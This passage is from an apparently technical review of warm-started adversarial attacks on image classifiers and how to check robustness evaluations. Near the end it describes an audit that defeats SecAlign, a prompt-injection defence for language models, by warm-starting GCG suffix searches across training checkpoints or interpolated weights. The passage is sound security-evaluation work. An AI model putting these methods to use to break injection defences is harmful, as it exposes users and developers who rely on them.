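Suya and colleagues attribute the poor starts to the surrogate and target relying on different features. A normally trained classifier can rely on faint patterns that correlate with the label, which a small perturbation can overwrite. Adversarial training discourages relying on them, so an attacker has to change something more substantial, such as the apparent shape of an object. If the target was trained this way, a perturbation that only overwrites faint patterns brings the image no closer to being misclassified.

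*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested whether the surrogate's robustness should match the target's, using ImageNet and a perturbation budget of 4/255. It ran the same attacks with a normally trained and an adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2 as the surrogate. One of them, the transfer attack GHOST, varies the surrogate's internal connections. Its success rate against Swin-L, one of the most robust models in RobustBench, was 0.53% with the normal surrogate and 8.16% with the robust one. Against a normally trained ResNet-50, the robust surrogate reduced GHOST's success rate from 49.36% to 17.95%. Averaged over all the attacks, robust surrogates raised the success rate by about 6 percentage points on robust targets and lowered it by 35 on the normal one.

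BASES reweights an ensemble of surrogates according to the target's responses. Its success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.26% with ten normally trained surrogates to 12.55% with a robust ensemble. This comparison is less clean because the robust ensemble included Swin-B, a smaller model with the same design and defence as Swin-L. The 1.26% result still shows the limits of reweighting, since no choice of weights could make up for having only normally trained surrogates.

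Another result supports matching the surrogate to the kinds of model the target contains. Djilani and colleagues tested nine defences with AutoAttack, and the one that ranked second combines a robust model with a normally trained one. Several transfer attacks from normally trained surrogates still fooled it more often than they fooled older adversarially trained models, probably because it contains a normally trained model.

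Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, reached a different conclusion about normally trained targets. They generated perturbations on four small ImageNet architectures, each in a normally trained and an adversarially trained version, and applied them to larger models. The table shows the larger models' average accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Normally trained targets |
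|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Normally trained | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Here the adversarially trained surrogates were better even against normal targets. Two differences could explain the conflict. Awad and colleagues trained their surrogates with a budget of only 2/255, which gives mild robustness, and they attacked with 16/255, four times the budget in *RobustBlack*. A lightly trained surrogate may not rely on the most fragile patterns while still resembling a normal model, and a large budget allows the bigger changes needed to fool a robust surrogate. A mildly robust surrogate is therefore a reasonable candidate when the attacker knows nothing about the target, at least for large budgets.

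There is less direct evidence about features. Awad and colleagues mapped which pixels contributed most to a model's decision. For a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs, while the normally trained one relied on feather texture and patches of background. A few such maps illustrate the explanation but don't test it. Djilani and colleagues measured gradients on 1,000 images and found that the gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of normal ones, even across very different architectures. But alignment is an imperfect predictor of which surrogates give good starts, since Suya and colleagues obtained good starts from surrogates whose gradients were almost orthogonal to the target's.

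The results from Djilani and colleagues and from Awad and colleagues all come from surrogate-based attacks that do not start a search from a finished surrogate perturbation. With full access to Swin-L, AutoAttack fooled it on about 26% of images. GHOST's best transfer rate was 8.16%, which left many vulnerable images on which a warm-started search might succeed. Only Suya and colleagues tested such searches on a robust target.

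### Differences in architecture

A surrogate with fragile features can still give perturbations that transfer well if the target has a similar architecture. Awad and colleagues found strong transfer between normally trained models from the same family, such as a small and a large DenseNet or a small and a large vision transformer. They also tested transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, and adversarially trained surrogates did better in both directions. For an unknown target, the surrogate's training may therefore matter more than its architecture.

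Models that label every pixel of an image show a larger gap between architectures. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) measured the overlap between predicted and true regions on street scenes. With no attack, the overlap was 72% to 80%. PGD on FCN, a convolutional surrogate, reduced it to 3% to 8% on seven other convolutional models, but only to 34% and 42% on two transformers. Using one of those transformers, Segformer, as the surrogate left the other at 43%, so a surrogate from the same broad family can still be a poor match.

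However, the surrogate does not always need to match the target closely. In Suya and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attacks on a DenseNet, replacing the small LeNet surrogates with deep networks improved the results only slightly.

### Too small a margin on the surrogate

If the attack stops as soon as it fools the surrogate, the image can still be well short of the target's class boundary. In *SoK*, Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a DenseNet-201. The attacks fooled the surrogates on all images almost immediately, but their success rate on the target kept rising for much longer. Running one attack longer raised that rate from below 20% to nearly 80%.

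The remedy is to run the surrogate attack for its full number of steps, even after the surrogate misclassifies the image. These experiments measured only transfer, so they don't show how much a larger margin would help a warm-started search. Early stopping probably didn't cause the poor starts on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, because PGD ran for 100 steps on both sets of surrogates.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

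Running the surrogate attack for longer can also make the perturbation worse. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, Suya and colleagues found that success on the target peaked after about ten iterations, while the surrogate's loss kept rising until the end because the later iterations were exploiting peculiarities of the surrogate. Djilani and colleagues ran nine transfer attacks for up to five times their usual number of iterations and gained at most about three percentage points against an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

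PGD's success rate also plateaus in Liu, Guo and Gao's results. Averaged over ten ImageNet targets, it was 13.4% after 10 steps, 14.1% after 20 and 13.7% after 40. On the three targets with defences, it was lower after 40 steps than after 10.

One remedy is to make the perturbation less specific to the surrogate. Gu and colleagues describe methods that randomly resize and pad the image at every step, or search for a perturbation that still works when the image is shifted. The shifting method came from the observation that different models use different regions of an image, especially after adversarial training. These transformations make the attack slightly less successful on the surrogate but more successful on the target.

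The attacker can also save images from several points in the surrogate attack, say after 5, 10, 20, 40 and 100 steps, and submit them all to the target. This takes five queries per original image instead of one, which is still few compared with a search that needs hundreds. The attacker then doesn't have to guess when extra steps stop helping, which can't be seen from the surrogate's loss.

### Starts trained for transfer

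Two methods reduce overfitting by optimising the starting point of the surrogate attack itself. Let φ_K(δ) be the perturbation that K steps of an attack on the surrogate produce from the starting perturbation δ. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss of an auxiliary model after those steps:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; L_{\text{aux}}\big(x+\phi_K(\delta),\,y\big)$$

This is a bilevel problem because evaluating any δ requires running the inner attack first. The auxiliary model, another model the attacker has, penalises starts that lead to perturbations specific to the surrogate.

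*Advancing Generalized Transfer Attack with Initialization Derived Bilevel Optimization* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version called BETAK. It computes the gradient for δ by working back through the steps of the inner attack, starting only from the step where the auxiliary models' loss is lowest to save computation. With PGD as the inner attack, BETAK had a success rate of 17.6% on a defended Inception-ResNet, compared with 5.5% for plain PGD and 12.4% for the best competing method. However, one of its two auxiliary models was an undefended Inception-ResNet, so BETAK had already used feedback from a model closely related to the target.

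Liu, Guo and Gao's method, BMAT, also changes the surrogate while it optimises the starting perturbation. It temporarily adjusts the surrogate's parameters to resist the current perturbation, so that the perturbation cannot depend on one fixed set of weaknesses. It then restores the original surrogate and runs ordinary PGD from the resulting perturbation. With ten final PGD steps, BMAT had an average success rate of 18.6% on the ten ImageNet targets, compared with 13.7% for 40 steps of plain PGD.

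The learned start inherits the biases of its auxiliary model. In the street-scene experiments, a convolutional auxiliary model made the attack stronger on other convolutional models, while Segformer made it stronger on the other transformer. The attacker still has to choose a relevant surrogate, and now has to choose a relevant auxiliary model too.

As in SPARK, the learned start initializes another search on the surrogate, so these are transfer results. An attacker could continue the search on the target from the finished perturbation, but neither paper measured how many queries that would save.

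### Flat regions, false peaks and impossible images

A start can also fail because of the target's loss around it. As in the one-pixel example, the search may have no slope to follow, or may climb to a local maximum too low to cause a mistake. With normally trained surrogates, 269 of Suya and colleagues' 1,000 warm starts were worse starting points for AutoZOOM than the original image. Such local maxima would produce this result, but so would random variation between searches. The paper doesn't report the loss along each search, which would distinguish the two explanations.

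In such cases, a larger first step, a restart from the original image, or a different surrogate can help. Scaling the surrogate perturbation down before the search would also leave more room to correct it, though none of these experiments tested that.

Untargeted attacks can also drift between wrong classes if they only lower the correct class's score, as Tariolle and Yger (2026) found in *Opportunistic Target Selection*. They addressed this by switching to a targeted attack on whichever wrong class was leading early in the search. The switch helped some query attacks on normally trained ImageNet models, but was redundant for attacks that already used a margin loss. It did not help on adversarially trained models, where images tended to be either easy or very hard to attack.

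Suya and colleagues' figures for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model fit this pattern. Cold AutoZOOM searches that succeeded took about 410 queries on average, while more than a third of the images remained unsolved after 4,000 queries. Some of those images may have no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, in which case no surrogate could provide a useful start.

The adversarially trained MNIST model is an extreme case because it keeps over 88% accuracy even against strong full-access attacks, which leaves few images open to attack. With normally trained surrogates, NES needed 17% fewer queries per success, mainly because the number of successes rose from 47 to 55 out of 1,000. A small reduction in queries on such a target may be due as much to the lack of vulnerable images as to a poor surrogate.

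### A pilot test for choosing a surrogate

Suya and colleagues suggest trying several ensembles on the first few images and keeping the one with the highest transfer rate. That can quickly expose a bad mismatch. With 50 images, transfer rates of 10.1% and 40.7% would produce about 5 and 20 successes, at a cost of 100 queries for the two ensembles. But surrogates with a low transfer rate can still provide useful starts, as they did on ImageNet, so a pilot should also measure the search:

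1. Make a perturbation with each surrogate for 20 to 50 images, submit them all to the target, and record the target's label and loss.
2. Keep the one or two surrogates whose failed perturbations bring the target's loss closest to the attacker's goal.
3. On about ten images that did not transfer, run the same search from the warm start and from the original image, with the same query limit.
4. Compare the two searches image by image, counting a failure as the full query limit.

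The target's loss is useful in the second step because it predicts how many queries a search will need. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, Suya and colleagues needed 1,248 queries to find ten more successes when they attacked the images in order of the target's loss at the warm start. Ordering the images by how quickly PGD had fooled the surrogates took 3,465 queries, and a random order took 26,336.

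The loss is less suitable for comparing a warm start with a cold one. It may be nearly flat at the original image, so almost any surrogate perturbation will look like progress. On ImageNet, cold searches took 32,490 queries to find the first success when ordered by the loss at the original image, compared with 22,178 in random order. The third step therefore directly measures how many queries each search needs.

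An evaluator with full access can make the loss easier to interpret by comparing the surrogate's perturbation with one made on the target itself. Gu and colleagues describe a ratio for this:

$$\alpha_1=\frac{\ell\big(f_t(x),\,f_t(x+\delta_s)\big)}{\ell\big(f_t(x),\,f_t(x+\delta_t)\big)}$$

f_t is the target's output, ℓ measures how far that output has moved, and δ_s and δ_t are the perturbations made on the surrogate and the target. A ratio near 1 means that δ_s moves the output about as far as a direct attack. If the target masks its gradients, however, δ_t may be weak, and the ratio will make the surrogate look better than it is.

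Ten images are enough to detect a large and consistent advantage. If neither start were better, the warm start would win on at least nine of ten images only about 1% of the time. If the warm start were better on 90% of images, it would win on at least nine of ten about 74% of the time. Images on which both searches fail don't show which start is better, so the pilot needs more images against an adversarially trained target, where both fail more often.

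The cold searches are the main source of extra queries. For AutoZOOM on the normally trained CIFAR-10 model, ten of them would take about 21,000 queries, at 2,143 per success on images that did not transfer. The hybrid attack saved 927 queries per success on this model, so the savings would offset the pilot's extra queries after about 23 successes. For a smaller batch, the attacker would do better to run only the first two steps and switch to a cold start if the first few warm-started searches stall.

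## How to check a result obtained from a warm start

The first version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang and colleagues' evaluation of the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence, reported robust accuracies of 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. The attack code let perturbations grow far beyond the stated budget of 8/255. With the budget enforced, the accuracies were 11.3% and 14%.

### How the budget stacked up

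Each stage of the attack started PGD from the previous stage's output. The PGD function clipped perturbations correctly, but it took only one image as input and used it both as the starting point and as the centre of the ε-ball. From the second stage on, the ball was therefore centred on an image that the attack had already changed. If x is the original image and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the output of stage k, with x⁽⁰⁾ = x, then

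$$\|x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon \ \text{ at every stage, so }\ \|x^{(k)}-x\|_\infty\le k\varepsilon$$

The table follows one pixel value that starts at 100 and that the gradient pushes upwards at every stage.

| Centre of the ball | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous stage's output | 108 | 116 | 124 |
| Original image | 108 | 108 | 108 |

Three stages allow a change of 24/255 instead of 8/255. The remedy is to pass the original image along with the starting point, as Suya and colleagues' hybrid attack does, and to clip the current image x′ to the original ball after every step:

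$$x' \leftarrow \min\big(\max(x',\,x-\varepsilon),\,x+\varepsilon\big)$$

Fort found the error in December 2024, after his own version of the attack, which tracked the size of the perturbation, gave inconsistent results. Running the original code, he measured perturbations of 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 (in units of 1/255) after the first four rounds. The default of 20 rounds allowed up to 160. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that a budget of half the pixel range is enough to turn any image solid grey, which leaves a classifier no better than guessing. The stacked budget exceeds half the pixel range in the sixteenth round. Zhang confirmed the error by email, and Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later.

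The error affected the part of the attack that used a warm start. Zhang and colleagues took the images transferred from the simplified copy, ran a few more PGD steps on the full defence, and then restarted this fine-tuning several times. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 27.5% to 19.8% with fine-tuning and to 3.5% with the restarts. Both versions of the evaluation give the same figures for the earlier stages. The later drops could come from the better starting point, the extra budget or both, so they are not evidence that the warm start helped.

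### Checking the final inputs separately

The evaluator should save the final images and test them with a script that shares no code with the attack. A check inside the PGD function would have passed in every round, because each call stayed within its own ball. The script loads the original images from the dataset, measures the largest change to each one, and confirms that all pixel values are valid. It then runs the full defence on the saved images and computes robust accuracy from those results alone, counting any image over the budget as a failed attack.

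Saving the images as ordinary 8-bit files shows whether the attack still works after rounding. A budget of 8/255 is a whole number of brightness levels, so rounding cannot push a valid image outside it.

Saved inputs also let other people check the result. Tramèr and colleagues offered their code or adversarial examples to the developers of all thirteen defences they attacked. The developers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the developers of the thirteenth did not reply.

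For a language model, the evaluator should save the suffix as text, since re-tokenising the text may not produce the original tokens. A suffix of 20 tokens on the surrogate can be longer on a target with a different tokeniser. The script should check the length in the target's tokens, confirm that the rest of the prompt is unchanged, and generate the reply again.

### A fair comparison with a cold start

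A valid adversarial example shows that the attack worked, but showing that the warm start helped requires a comparison with a cold-started search given the same resources. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, made this comparison for SecAlign, a defence that trains a language model to ignore instructions hidden in the data it processes. Their attack runs GCG on a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in that training, and starts each search from the suffix found on the previous checkpoint. For each prompt, they gave a cold-started search on the finished model as many steps as the whole series had used. On one Llama model, the extra steps raised the cold search's success rate from 6% to 12%, while the warm-started attack reached 88%.

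This comparison could still have been a stricter test of the warm start. The cold searches stopped if the loss stayed the same for 250 steps, so some may not have used their full allowance. A stronger baseline would use the remainder for restarts from new random suffixes. Yang and colleagues tested random restarts, but with only 500 steps per prompt, whereas the series of checkpoints took about 3,000 on average in a test on 20 prompts.

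Counting steps was reasonable here because a GCG step took about the same time on every checkpoint. If the surrogate is smaller than the target, the evaluator has to convert the steps into computation. For example, if a surrogate step takes a quarter as much computation as a target step, an attack with 100 steps on the surrogate and 100 on the target takes as much computation as a cold search of 125 steps on the target. When queries are limited, the evaluator should include the transfer checks and any queries used to choose the surrogate in the query total, and report the surrogate's computation separately.

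Both searches should also run on the same inputs. Suppose that, out of 100 images the target classifies correctly, both searches fool it on 48, only the warm-started search on 12, only the cold-started search on 2, and neither on 38. The success rates are 60% for the warm start and 50% for the cold start. If these came from two separate sets of 100 images, the difference would have a standard error of about seven points and could easily be due to chance. But because the images are the same, we can look at the 14 on which the results differed, and the warm-started search succeeded on 12 of them. If neither start were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

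To estimate the defence's robustness, the evaluator should take the worst result for each input. Carlini and colleagues recommend this over computing each attack's average and then choosing the strongest attack. If c is 1 when the target classifies an attacked image correctly and 0 otherwise, and A is the set of attacks, the estimate is

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_{a\in A} c\big(a(x)\big)$$

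In the example, at least one search fools the target on 62 images, so robust accuracy is 38%, lower than the 40% found by the warm-started search alone. The 38% figure uses the computation of both searches, so it belongs in the estimate of robustness and not in the comparison of starts.

Taking the worst result from several attempts can exaggerate success against a random defence. Suppose a defence misclassifies an image 10% of the time even without an attack. If an evaluator makes 20 attempts, tests each once and counts any mistake as a success, the chance of recording a success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, even if the perturbations do nothing. The evaluator should instead choose one final image and test it repeatedly with fresh randomness. Carlini and colleagues also suggest fixing the defence's random choices and attacking that version. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault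 unrelated to the randomness.

Confidence intervals show how much the choice of inputs could affect the result. Yang and colleagues use the Wilson interval, because the usual approximation has zero width when an attack succeeds on none or all of the inputs. For an observed success rate p̂ on n inputs, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

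With 50 prompts, the confidence interval around a 12% success rate runs from 5.6% to 23.8%, and the interval around 88% runs from 76.2% to 94.4%. Zero successes in 50 attempts would be compatible with a success rate of up to 7.1%. These intervals don't include the variation between repeated searches on the same prompt, which the evaluator has to measure by running the search again.

### Planting an example for the attack to find

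When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a unit test that removes this ambiguity by modifying the target so that an adversarial example always exists. For each test image:

1. Draw random points well inside the ε-ball and at least one point on its boundary.
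2. Run them through the target up to its last layer and record the features, the numbers that the last layer would normally turn into class scores.
3. Train a new two-class last layer that puts the original image and the inner points in one class and the boundary points in the other. Skip the image if no such layer separates them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the modified model, and check whether it finds a permitted image in the second class.

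Every boundary point is an adversarial example for the modified model, so a sufficiently strong attack should almost always succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues set the passing success rate at 95%. They also try about as many random points as the attack takes steps. If random guessing succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy or the attack is weak.

The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this test. In one case, the attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let the model's normalisation statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised that rate to 100%, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

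Zhang and colleagues applied the test to the attack used in the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The attack scored 60%, meaning it missed planted examples on about two images in five, so its failure to fool the defence on a real image was weak evidence that the image was safe.

Zimmermann and colleagues say that the test also works for transfer-based attacks, but for a warm-started attack the surrogate has to be adapted first. The test gives the target a new last layer and therefore a different task, so a surrogate with its old last layer would produce perturbations for the old task. The evaluator could train a matching two-class layer on the surrogate's features, using the same inner and boundary points, and then run the whole attack. For a defence such as Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the modified target should keep CrossMax, because removing it would also remove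 the gradient masking that the attack has to overcome.

Running a test with planted adversarial examples from both a warm and a cold start would show whether the surrogate helps the search get past the defence's gradients. Every image has a planted example, so images without one cannot hide a difference between the two starts. But the planted examples are random points, and a surrogate that helps find them may still rely on the wrong features for the original task.

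The test misses other faults too. One flawed evaluation passed even though it called the attack with the model's predicted label instead of the true one. The attack moved images away from that label, so it corrected the model's mistake on some images that were already misclassified. The test could not reveal this because the modified model classifies every original image correctly. An attack with a stacked budget could also pass unless the test measures distance from the original image. Conversely, four improved attacks that broke their defences still scored below 95%. Their successes were valid, though stronger attacks might have succeeded on more images.

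### What a success or a failure proves

Anyone with access to the target can confirm that an adversarial example is valid by running the target on it. A success from a warm start is as good as one from a cold start, because how the attacker found the example doesn't matter. Such a success shows that the vulnerability exists, but not that the defence's underlying idea is worthless. Tramèr and colleagues make this distinction about the defences they broke, some of which may still add robustness in another form.

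An adversarial example may still exist when an attack from a warm start fails to find one. Doubling the number of steps, allowing a much larger budget or starting from the unmodified input may show that the search was inadequate. Only a mathematical proof can rule out adversarial examples, and Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs generally cover a specific set of inputs.

| Attacker's access | What a valid success shows | What a failure leaves open |
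|---|---|---|
| Full access, including training checkpoints | The finished model is vulnerable | Whether a different search would succeed |
| The finished model's parameters | Anyone who has those parameters can find the vulnerability | Whether checkpoints or a different search would help |
| Queries only | An outsider can find it with that many queries | Whether more queries, gradients or a better surrogate would help |
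| One submission of a transferred perturbation | An outsider can exploit it without searching on the target | Whether any search on the target would succeed |

### Attackers without checkpoints

One objection to audits like Yang and colleagues' is that real attackers rarely have a model's training checkpoints, and those attacking a hosted service don't have a copy of the defence either. A developer could reasonably care more about attacks that outsiders can carry out. The objection is weaker when the surrogate is a simplified copy of the target, because anyone with the target's code and parameters can make one by removing a component.

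Yang and colleagues reply that security evaluations should assume a strong adversary, just as cryptographers assume that the enemy knows the system. Developers have better grounds for trusting a defence that survives an attacker with more access than any real one, and if the defence fails, they learn about the weakness before release. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may keep some information secret, provided that the secret is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. Checkpoints make a poor secret because a developer cannot replace them without retraining the model. An attacker who has both the undefended and the defended parameters can also approximate the checkpoints by interpolation, and Yang and colleagues achieved a 90% success rate on 20 prompts this way.

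The researchers also found suffixes that worked on a separately released model whose checkpoints they did not use, with a success rate of 63.9%. Other research groups have since broken the same kind of defence with attacks that need no checkpoints. These results are good evidence that the audit found real weaknesses, but weaker evidence of who can exploit them. Interpolation requires both sets of parameters, which the developer of a closed model does not publish, and suffixes from surrogates in two other model families had a success rate of 0%. A successful audit of a closed model therefore shows that the weakness exists, but the risk from outsiders has to be measured separately, using only the access they would have.
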